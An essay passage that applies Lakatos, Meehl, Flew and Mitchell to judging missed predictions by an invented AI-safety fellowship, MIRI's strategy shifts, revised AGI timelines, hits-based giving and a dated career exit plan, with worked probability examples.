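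A funder can fill this gap by agreeing on a limit in advance, for example one based on how long the idea's supporters expect to wait for a first visible effect. The limit may cut off an idea that would eventually have succeeded, but the funder only has to decide how much to spend on finding out whether the idea is true, not prove it false.

### Earning the right to defend a theory

The American psychologist Paul Meehl wanted a rule that working researchers could use. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that theories in much of psychology were neither refuted nor confirmed, but faded away as people lost interest. In 1990 he set out everything that a researcher tests at once:

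(T · Aₜ · Aᵢ · Cₚ · Cₙ) → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

The dots mean "and", the arrow means "implies", and O₁ ⊃ O₂ means "if we observe O₁, we will also observe O₂". An example from Meehl (1990), *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, shows what the other symbols stand for. A researcher has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. She makes some students anxious by falsely telling them they failed an exam. She then asks them to make up stories about pictures, and scores the stories for signs that the students want company.

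| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | The theory under test | Stress affects the need for company differently in introverts and extraverts |
| Aₜ | Other theories about the subject | Students who hear that they failed become anxious |
| Aᵢ | Theories about the instruments | The stories reveal how much a student wants company |
| Cₚ | Other things are equal | The news doesn't cause some other reaction that hides the effect |
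| Cₙ | The conditions of the experiment | The assistant delivered the news as planned |

If the stories don't differ as predicted, at least one of the five is false. A top student, for instance, may be angry instead of anxious because she knows the mark must be a mistake. Meehl thought that the auxiliary theories in psychology were often about as doubtful as the theory under test. If the researcher gives each of the four assumptions an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. At least one is therefore more likely than not to be false, and she could blame it for the failed prediction.

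In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl argued that a researcher should excuse a theory's failed prediction only if the theory has "money in the bank" and is not clearly degenerating. A theory earns this credit through correct predictions that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false.

His example is a theory of the weather. If a forecaster correctly predicts that it will rain some time next April, nobody is impressed. If she correctly names the five days on which it will rain, scientists start to take an interest, and they are much more interested if she also gets the amount of rain on each day right. If everyone already knows that exactly five days will be rainy, and any five are equally likely, a guess at which five has a 1 in 142,506 chance of being right.

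Meehl also gave credit for near misses. If the forecaster gets four of the five days right, her prediction is strictly false, but a guesser would get four right only about once in 1,140 attempts. She has good reason to keep her theory and look for the mistake. A forecaster who predicted "some rain in April" and saw none also made only one mistake, but she would have no such reason to keep her theory.

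Correctly predicting that one group will score higher than another gives a theory very little support. Meehl thought that almost everything about people is correlated with everything else, at least slightly. When he and David Lykken tested every pair among 45 variables, 92% of the relationships were statistically significant. One was a correlation between the practical courses boys preferred at school and the branch of the Lutheran church they belonged to. If some difference nearly always exists, a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly about half the time, provided the study is large enough to detect it.

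Meehl's rule explains why it was reasonable to search for Vulcan. Newton's theory had successfully predicted the return of Halley's comet and the position of Neptune, so astronomers had good reason to look for a missing planet before looking for a new law of gravity, even though they never found the planet.

The credit also belongs only to the claim that implied the successful prediction. For example, people who foresaw rapid progress in AI earned credit for their views about AI, not for the claim that their community would make AI safer.

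However, the rule would prevent supporters of a new theory from defending it after an early failure, because the theory has had no chance to build a track record. Lakatos wanted critics to treat young research programmes leniently, because some take decades to make their first successful predictions.

### The invisible gardener and the stranger

Two philosophers of religion clearly distinguished protective hedging from legitimate patience. In *Theology and Falsification* (1950), Antony Flew retold John Wisdom's story of two explorers who find flowers and weeds growing in a jungle clearing. One explorer says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch but see nobody. The believer suggests that the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds. Nothing disturbs the fence, and the dogs never bark. The believer still insists that there is a gardener, but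 one who has no scent, makes no sound and cannot feel electric shocks. The skeptic asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". The believer's first revision was not so bad, though. Like Le Verrier's claim that there was a planet nobody had yet seen, it allowed a new test, since an invisible man might still have touched the fence. He went wrong after that test failed, when he said the gardener also had no scent, made no sound and could not be detected in any other way. By then he expected to observe exactly what the skeptic expected, so no observation could change either person's mind.

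Basil Mitchell replied to Flew with a story about a country under wartime occupation. A member of the resistance meets a stranger one night and talks with him for hours. The stranger says he secretly commands the resistance and asks the man to trust him whatever happens. The man is deeply impressed. Afterwards he sometimes sees the stranger helping the resistance, and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing its members over to the enemy. His friends complain. The man still believes the stranger is on their side, but he admits that the handovers count against this belief.

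This admission separates him from the explorer. He hasn't redefined "on our side" to include betraying people, so his claim means what it did on the first night, and events could still prove it false. He has decided only that the evidence does not yet outweigh his reasons for trust.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the man is 95% sure after their first meeting that the stranger is on his side, and that each betrayal is four times as likely if the stranger is an enemy. If the betrayals are independent, his confidence should fall to 83% after one, 54% after two and 23% after three. He can reasonably keep trusting the stranger after one betrayal, but not after a dozen. The explorer's confidence never has to fall, because he adjusts his claim each time evidence counts against it.

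One conversation gives the man little of the track record that Meehl's test requires, because an enemy agent would also have tried to make a good impression that night. If the man had been only 60% sure at first, a single betrayal would reduce his confidence to 27%.

The man in Mitchell's story refuses to tell his friends what the stranger would have to do to prove him wrong, and Mitchell thought nobody could say in advance exactly when continued trust would become unreasonable. That may be right about loyalty to a person, which would mean little if it came with a list of conditions. But a donor has no such bond with a fellowship. She can ask the directors both to be honest about the evidence, as Mitchell wanted, and to say what would make them give up, as Popper wanted.

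### From theories to plans

A theory of impact is a plan as well as a prediction, so some of these rules apply differently. The fellowship's directors can help make their prediction come true by finding better mentors or teaching better courses, and they can make it false by giving up, whereas Le Verrier could not affect Neptune's position.

Changing the plan after a failure is therefore often good management, as when a teacher rewrites a course after her pupils fail an exam. But if the directors redesign the fellowship, they should say what result they now expect and by when. Otherwise each new version can protect the claim from being disproved, as each new quality protected the claim about the invisible gardener.

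Failures are also harder to interpret when success depends on effort. Suppose that a sound plan has a 60% chance of success with full funding but only 20% with half, and that an unsound plan has a 10% chance either way. A donor who is 50% confident that the plan is sound should lower that confidence to 31% if it fails with full funding, but only to 47% if it fails with half. Supporters can exploit this by saying after every failure that nobody tried hard enough. To prevent this, they should state at the start how much money, time and staff a fair trial requires, as OpenAI did in part when it promised its Superalignment team a fixed share of computing power.

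Lakatos's rule that scientists should keep a theory until they have a better one is less useful for plans. Physicists who gave up Newton's theory in 1859 would have had no other theory to calculate with. But a donor who gives up on the fellowship still has $5 million, which she can spend on research or save. Either option can be better than the fellowship even if no one has shown that the theory behind it is false.

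The donor also needs to predict what the next class of fellows will achieve, and a good record may not be enough for that. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked how a scientist could choose a theory to rely on for predictions without assuming that the future will resemble the past. He was told that science aims at the best explanations and that the best ones survive severe tests. *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020) quotes Salmon, who felt that Popper's followers had "given the run-around" to people with this kind of question. Lakatos admitted that his own method needed an additional principle to connect a programme's record with the truth. The donor has to assume that future fellows, mentors and employers will be similar to past ones, but she can at least check whether they are.

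Practical projects are easier to judge in one respect, because people can sometimes measure whether they work without knowing why. Meehl said that most of his criticisms did not apply to purely practical questions, such as whether a certain test result predicts suicide. A farmer can find out that a fertiliser increases his harvest without understanding how it works. Likewise, a donor can measure whether the fellowship gets people into safety jobs without having a correct theory of how. Nobody can yet measure the later links, so for those she has to rely on the theory and whatever credit it has earned.

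In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to find out what it can do. He argued that scientists should accept a theory only if it has solved more problems than its rivals, but that they can rationally pursue one that has solved fewer if it has recently been solving problems faster than they have. Without a distinction like this, scientists could never have had a good reason to start work on a new theory while an older one was still more successful.

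A donor who pays for one class of fellows and a proper comparison group is pursuing the directors' idea. A student who gives up a medical career because she expects to influence a critical decision in 2035 is much closer to accepting it, and she needs stronger evidence than the donor does.

Pursuing a theory after a failed prediction still has to teach somebody something. If the directors run five more classes without following the near misses, they will spend another $25 million and their claim will be no better tested. A plan can also do harm while people are still exploring it, whereas the astronomers who looked for Vulcan lost only observing time during some eclipses. The more serious the possible harm, the stronger the evidence a donor should require before paying even for a trial.

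## Judging a missed prediction and deciding whether to go on

The directors of the invented fellowship predicted a gap of at least 15 percentage points between fellows and near misses, but the evaluator found a gap of 8. They had agreed to close the fellowship only if the gap fell below 5 points, so the result doesn't trigger the stopping rule. The donor has to judge whether the directors' explanation for the shortfall is sound and decide whether to pay for another class.

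### Five questions about a revised claim

The tests that Lakatos, Meehl and Flew proposed for theories suggest five questions to ask anyone who revises a claim after a failed prediction.

1. Did the original claim allow for this delay?
2. Does the revised claim predict something new, by a date?
3. Would the supporter accept the same excuse from a rival?
4. Has this claim earned credit through successful predictions, or has only a related claim done so?
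5. What result would now end the work?

A bad answer to the first question isn't decisive, because people can learn that they misjudged how long something takes. The second and fifth questions matter most, because if a supporter can't answer them, no later evidence could count against her claim.

### Two explanations for the 8-point gap

The directors might say that the gap was small because near misses found other training. The evaluator can test this with records she already has. She followed 300 near misses over three classes, and 120 of them (40%) had safety jobs after two years, compared with 48% of fellows. Suppose 100 of the 300 had joined a rival programme. If that programme's training explains the small gap, the other 200 should have done worse. The directors predict that only 28% of them have safety jobs, 20 points below the fellows. If the training made no difference, the gap for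 those 200 should stay near 8 points.

The rival probably chose the more promising near misses, so the evaluator should also compare people it narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected.

Even if the directors are right, the explanation may not help them much. If near misses did well because they could train elsewhere, many fellows could have trained elsewhere too. The training would be useful, but the fellowship would be easy to replace, and its effect on who enters the field would still be about 8 people in 100. If a rival programme was already full, however, near misses who joined it took places from other people, and the field would lose more than 8 people in 100 if the fellowship closed. The directors should therefore find out how many good applicants the rival turned away.

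Their other explanation is that the impact will come once alumni are senior. Any programme could say this in any year, so it is hedging until they attach a date and a threshold. It also doesn't explain the miss, because the prediction was about alumni entering the field, and those who never enter it won't become senior in it.

The directors could turn it into a proper claim by predicting that fellows rise faster than near misses who entered the field. There are 144 fellows and 120 near misses with safety jobs. They might predict that by 31 December 2034, the share whose jobs include deciding whether to release AI systems will be at least 10 percentage points higher among these fellows than among these near misses. If there were no real difference, and about a fifth of each group held such jobs, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

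| Question | "Near misses found other training" | "Impact will come when alumni are senior" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the claim allow for it? | No, though the rival may have opened after the directors made their prediction | No, the directors gave fellows two years to enter the field |
| Is there a new prediction? | Yes, a 20-point gap for near misses who didn't join the rival | Only once the directors add the 10-point gap by the end of 2034 |
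| Would they accept it from a rival? | Yes, if the rival agreed to the same check | Probably not |
| Has the claim earned credit? | A little, since fellows did better, but selection may explain that | None, since nobody has followed alumni into senior posts |
| What would end the work? | A gap that stays near 8 points after the check | A gap below 10 points at the end of 2034 |

A skeptic who says that good selection explains all 8 points has to answer the same questions and should accept a check on her claim. Applicants' estimates of their prospects, collected before admission, suggested that selection explained 5 of the 8 points.

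### What the miss does to the rest of the chain

The figures for the later links in the fellowship's chain multiply to 0.036. The table shows this product multiplied by each successive figure for the first link, the share of fellows who entered AI safety because of the fellowship.

| Figure for the first link | Chance that a fellow changes a decision | Cost per such fellow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 in 100, the original claim | 0.018 | $2.8 million |
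| 20 in 100, the claim after the directors lowered it | 0.0072 | $6.9 million |
| 8 in 100, the measured gap | 0.0029 | $17 million |
| 3 in 100, if selection explains the other 5 | 0.0011 | $46 million |

The directors deserve some credit for cutting the figure from 0.018 to 0.0072 before they had any results. But the measured gap lowers it further. For the seniority explanation to bring it back to 0.0072 with a first link of 0.08, the later links would have to multiply to 0.09, two and a half times their original product. That would happen if every fellow who stayed in the field reached an important post, instead of the 40% the directors originally expected.

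Whether the donor should pay for another class depends on her alternatives. If a research grant would change an equally important decision for $10 million, she should make the grant. If her best alternative costs $30 million, she should probably fund another class, unless she thinks selection explains most of the gap. Either way, she should first ask for the check on the near misses, because it costs far less than $5 million.

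### MIRI's changes of strategy

Real organisations rarely leave such a clear record. MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, originally aimed to build a safe superintelligence itself. By 2014 it was concentrating on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would behave. In 2018 it announced new lines of research and decided to keep most of the results private. Two years later it told its supporters that this research had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical work, because it no longer expected researchers to solve the problem in time. By August 2025 its president, Nate Soares, was saying "We've run out of time" to develop adequate technological safeguards, according to *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025).

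In MIRI's favour, it publicly admitted failure, which few organisations do, and then stopped the work that had failed. Its current strategy also follows from its long-standing belief that making superintelligent AI safe is extremely hard. If technical work can't succeed in time, it makes sense to ask governments for more time.

A critic will notice that the route to impact has changed several times in 25 years, while the central belief that the problem is very hard has stayed the same. Each failure supports that belief only weakly, because a small institute would probably have failed even if the problem were only moderately hard. If the chance of failure was 95% for a very hard problem and 85% for a moderately hard one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

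Both readings fit the history. A good stopping rule would require abandoning a failed method, so the critic's complaint about changing routes is weaker than it looks. MIRI is more vulnerable on the fifth question. To answer it, MIRI could say by what date it expects the American and Chinese governments to be negotiating a halt to the most dangerous development, and what it will do if they aren't.

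The wider movement has also changed its name. Landau-Taylor recounts that members first called their cause "AI safety", then "AI alignment", and that Yudkowsky later coined "AI notkilleveryoneism". Landau-Taylor, himself a critic, says the names changed because people with smaller concerns kept adopting them. Renaming could look like an attempt to escape old claims, but it does no harm if the people using the new name keep the old predictions.

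### When the expected date of powerful AI moves

Timelines, or forecasts of when AI will become extremely powerful, have also changed. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. That August, OpenAI released its model GPT-5, which many users found disappointing.

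*Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of Lovely's article for MIT Technology Review, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's chief AI adviser, said the predictions of doom had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said events had in effect disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. Lovely introduces the same article in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* as a set of interviews about why researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were still worried.

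Whether their lack of doubt was reasonable depends on what each person had claimed. If 2027 passes without powerful AI, that disproves a prediction that it would arrive that year, but not the claim that AI will be dangerous once it is powerful. Some claims are harder to test. In the summer of 2025, Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said the world was two years away from "something we could lose control over". The summer of 2027 may not settle whether he was right, because people can disagree about what they could have lost control of.

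Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, handled the same disappointment more precisely in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which he said might have meant AI systems that could succeed half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours. That hadn't happened by August. The length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but without the jump he had thought possible.

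Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and in July they provisionally raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before allowing for any help from AI itself. They didn't choose the most favorable grading method, though people grading their own forecasts have reason to. A simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75% instead of 65%, but they considered it a worse measure.

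Their dates have since moved the other way. Kokotajlo's April post, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By November he thought the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The main new evidence came from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

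A supporter can point out that people who only want to protect a theory move its dates in one direction. A critic can reply that a forecast is little help in planning a career if it swings by years within months. Zvi Mowshowitz partly agreed with both in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought the changes were in the right direction, but that people should have made many of them months earlier and that some people were now overreacting.

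The broader record doesn't support the view that people in AI always expect too much too soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and they did so only slightly.

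### How much a quiet 2027 should count

Mowshowitz also tried to decide the penalty in advance, arguing in *AI #194* that if 2027 passes without upheaval, the people who warned about it should lose some credibility, but only about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others thought Clinton was almost certain to win.

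The size of the loss depends on how confident the warning was. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will take over AI research in 2027, while a skeptic gives 5%. If the takeover doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.95 = 0.63, and someone who had trusted them equally should now put 39% on the first forecaster. If the first forecaster had said 80%, the ratio would be 0.21 and the 39% would be 17%. Mowshowitz's comparison is therefore fair for people who described 2027 as a possibility, but it understates the loss for anyone who treated it as the expected outcome.

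The penalty also builds up. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance each year for three years, a skeptic gives it 5%, and it never happens. An observer who began 50% confident that the forecaster was right rather than the skeptic should drop to about 20%. Moving the predicted date each year is legitimate as long as each missed year still counts against the forecaster.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from June 2025, predicted that the predicted dates would slip and proposed that the whole community reconsider its focus on doom if the situation felt much the same in 2028. One reader objected that this ignored the predictions people had registered. The author accepted the criticism and explained a different worry, that the mood would darken whether or not the danger grew. The worry is a good one, but people's feelings can't show whether the danger has grown. To judge that,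 the community would need to name measures now, such as the share of AI research that AI does without help, or the number of serious security incidents.

Critics should meet the same standard. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* asks readers to save the post until the bubble bursts and then do some soul-searching. But a crash in share prices would be better evidence that investors had overpaid than that AI isn't dangerous, since the internet kept growing after the crash of 2000. A critic who wants a crash to count should also say what he will concede if none comes by a certain date. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025) does better by putting a claim and a date in its title, although people will have to agree on what AGI means.

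Some skeptics have also revised their predictions after they failed. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, at each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent. The Argument, an online magazine, reviewed predictions about AI in 2025 and found that those based mainly on liking or hating the technology had done badly. Anyone who rejects the claim that the next model will bring the danger should be equally hard on the claim that it will reveal AI's limits.

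### Being right about AI is not the same as reducing risk

The AI safety community's forecasting record is only weak evidence about whether its work reduces risk. Supporters often point out that the community expected rapid progress when most experts didn't, and some former skeptics now trust it much more. But if good forecasts have a probability of 0.6 when the community's work reduces risk and 0.5 when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and someone who starts out 50% confident that the work reduces risk should move to about 55%.

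The credit also applies mainly to technical predictions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Kokotajlo. The technical ones mostly came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering. The ones about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. An indirect theory of impact depends most on this second kind of prediction, because it relies heavily on politics and on what happens inside organisations, such as whether leaders listen to a worried employee.

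In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly separates predictions about AI progress from predictions about its effects. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but that this makes the lack of large effects on growth, jobs and daily life more puzzling. Forecasters could still turn out to be right about those effects, but they haven't earned credit for them yet.

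When skeptics ask for evidence of reduced risk, supporters tend to list safety institutes, outside evaluators and training programmes, most of which are intermediate steps. Supporters can fairly reply that there is no direct evidence because AI hasn't yet been powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so nobody could have prevented one. But the donor still has to guess whether the intermediate steps will lead to reduced risk.

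A good forecasting record makes the last links more valuable if they hold, because powerful AI is then more likely to arrive and there is more harm to prevent. But it can also weaken the case for a particular plan. If the forecasters who expect a crisis in 2027 or 2028 are right, a fellowship whose alumni would influence decisions in 2035 is probably too slow.

### Testing a portfolio that expects failures

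A funder might reply that one disappointing fellowship means nothing, because she expects most of her projects to fail. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended this approach in 2016 under the name "hits-based giving". He argued that a few enormous successes can make up for many failures, and gave the example of the heiress Katharine McCormick, who funded the research behind the contraceptive pill.

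He was right that a single failure is weak evidence about a funder who makes risky bets. But the defence also implies a success rate across all her projects. Suppose she expects 10% of them to succeed. If she is right and the projects are independent, the chance that 20 in a row fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The table compares this portfolio with one in which only 1% succeed, for an observer who at first thinks the two equally likely.

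| Projects, all failed | Probability if 10% succeed | Probability if 1% succeed | New confidence in the 10% figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 13% |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.67 | 2% |

Twenty failures without a success should worry the funder, and forty should almost persuade her that she has misjudged her success rate. She has to define success before making the grants and set a date by which each project counts as a failure. Otherwise she can always say it is too early to judge a disappointing project. If each project costs $5 million and two in twenty succeed, each success must also be worth at least $50 million to her to justify the spending, so a few good job placements would not be enough.

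Like fellows, projects can fail together if AI companies don't listen to outsiders. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the companies listen. If they do, 20% of projects succeed, and if they don't, none do. The average success rate is still 10%, but the chance of no success in 40 projects is now about 50% instead of 1.5%. The funder can truthfully say that forty failures were quite likely, but they should also make her almost certain that the companies don't listen, which is an even better reason to stop funding projects that need them to.

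A portfolio built around rare, large effects can also cause large harms, as critics say Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did, so the funder should count the harms as well as the successes.

### How long to wait when time may be short

Giving a theory more time after a missed prediction is riskier if timelines are short. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes such near dates as an outlier even in the AI safety community, where most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

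A few years may still be too short for the fellowship to work. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 40% chance that the most important decisions will come before anyone in the next class could hold an important post. Then the chance that a fellow changes one of those decisions drops from 0.0029 to 0.0017, and the cost of each success rises from $17 million to about $29 million.

Bergal replied that many newcomers do useful work within a year, and she concludes that most capacity building still looks very good even if time is very short. She makes a partial exception for work with high-school students, though someone else in the discussion said that even they are sometimes that fast. Her answer rests on the people she has seen, and people who start quickly are easier to notice than people who spend three years looking for a job. The directors could test it by publishing the share of each class,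 and of the near misses, who produce something that an outside organisation uses within 12 months.

Her critics also argued that if AI soon does most junior research work, experienced researchers will gain little from mentoring beginners, and beginners will get fewer chances to learn. One critic therefore suggested giving less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment, but agreed that the problem was much smaller for policy and communications. A donor who accepts this might fund a programme for experienced civil servants and stop funding one for first-year students.

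There is also an argument for building capacity quickly. Another participant expected a great deal of new money from people who had grown rich at Anthropic, which would leave the field short of good people and projects to spend it on. Training takes time to set up, so it should start before the money arrives. If the money comes, good posts staying empty for lack of candidates would show that the argument was right, while dozens of strong candidates for each post would show that the field needed something else.

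Supporters can't assume fast benefits when they argue for a programme and slow ones when they explain why it has no results. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that "every year we're somewhat better off" because of capacity building done that year or the year before. If benefits arrive that quickly, five years is plenty of time for a programme to show some. Supporters who say the benefits take ten years can't also present the programme as a good response to a crisis in 2028.

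Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than the world may have, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. The fellowship could avoid both problems by placing some fellows straight away with organisations that test AI systems, while others prepare for senior posts. Each group would need its own prediction, so that success in one couldn't hide failure in the other.

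Another defence of capacity building is that nobody knows which work lowers the risk, so the field should gather people and money until it does know. This implies that if years pass and the next step is no clearer, the donor should stop building capacity and spend her money on something with known benefits, such as malaria nets.

Suppose two more classes cost $10 million, and she has another $50 million to give afterwards. If there is a 20% chance that the people she trains will help her find a way to make the $50 million do twice as much good, the expected gain is $10 million, which just covers the cost. If the chance is only 5%, the expected gain is $2.5 million and she should stop. To judge which estimate is closer, she could write down the questions whose answers would change her giving, such as whether companies delay releases when outside testers object. After two years she can check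 whether anyone has answered them, and whether people whose training she funded helped.

### One career plan with a date and an exit

Individuals face the same choice with less money and fewer years. In an October 2026 article, 80,000 Hours (2026) asked staff at AI companies whether events had overtaken their projects, and advised them to move immediately if their current project wasn't their best opportunity to delay self-improving AI or to stop it ending in disaster. This is a kind of stopping rule, but each reader has to decide what her best opportunity is, and someone who likes her job will tend to decide that her current project qualifies.

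Suppose a software engineer joins an AI company in January 2027 to build career capital. Three safety organisations turned her down in 2026, and she hopes the job will make her more useful to them. No outcome could disprove "I'll be able to do more good later", so she writes a prediction that could turn out to be false: "By 31 December 2028, at least one of those three organisations will offer me a job."

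She gives this a 70% chance if the company is teaching her what safety organisations need. She still gives it 35% if it isn't, because two more years of experience anywhere would help. If she is 60% confident in the plan at the start, an offer should raise her confidence to 75%, and no offer should lower it to about 41%.

Her exit condition is to resign by 31 March 2029 if she has no offer by that date. She gives a copy of the plan to a friend outside the company, who will decide whether an offer counts. She also saves six months of living expenses during her first year, before she gets used to the salary. Because she might do harm while she waits, she will also leave at once if she spends most of any three-month period making models more capable. Because powerful AI might arrive before 2029, she will review the plan at the end of 2027. If AI is doing most of the company's research by then,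 she will take the most useful safety job she can get instead of waiting for a better one.

If an offer comes, she should take it, since she built career capital in order to use it. If she stayed because a promotion was close, she would be replacing a claim about career capital with one about influence inside the company. The new claim would need its own date and threshold, such as a release she expects to help delay by the end of 2029.

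If no offer comes, she may want to blame a hiring freeze, so her friend can check whether the three organisations hired anyone for similar roles in 2028. If they hired nobody, the test wasn't fair, and she can reasonably extend the deadline once, by six months. If they hired other people, she should resign.
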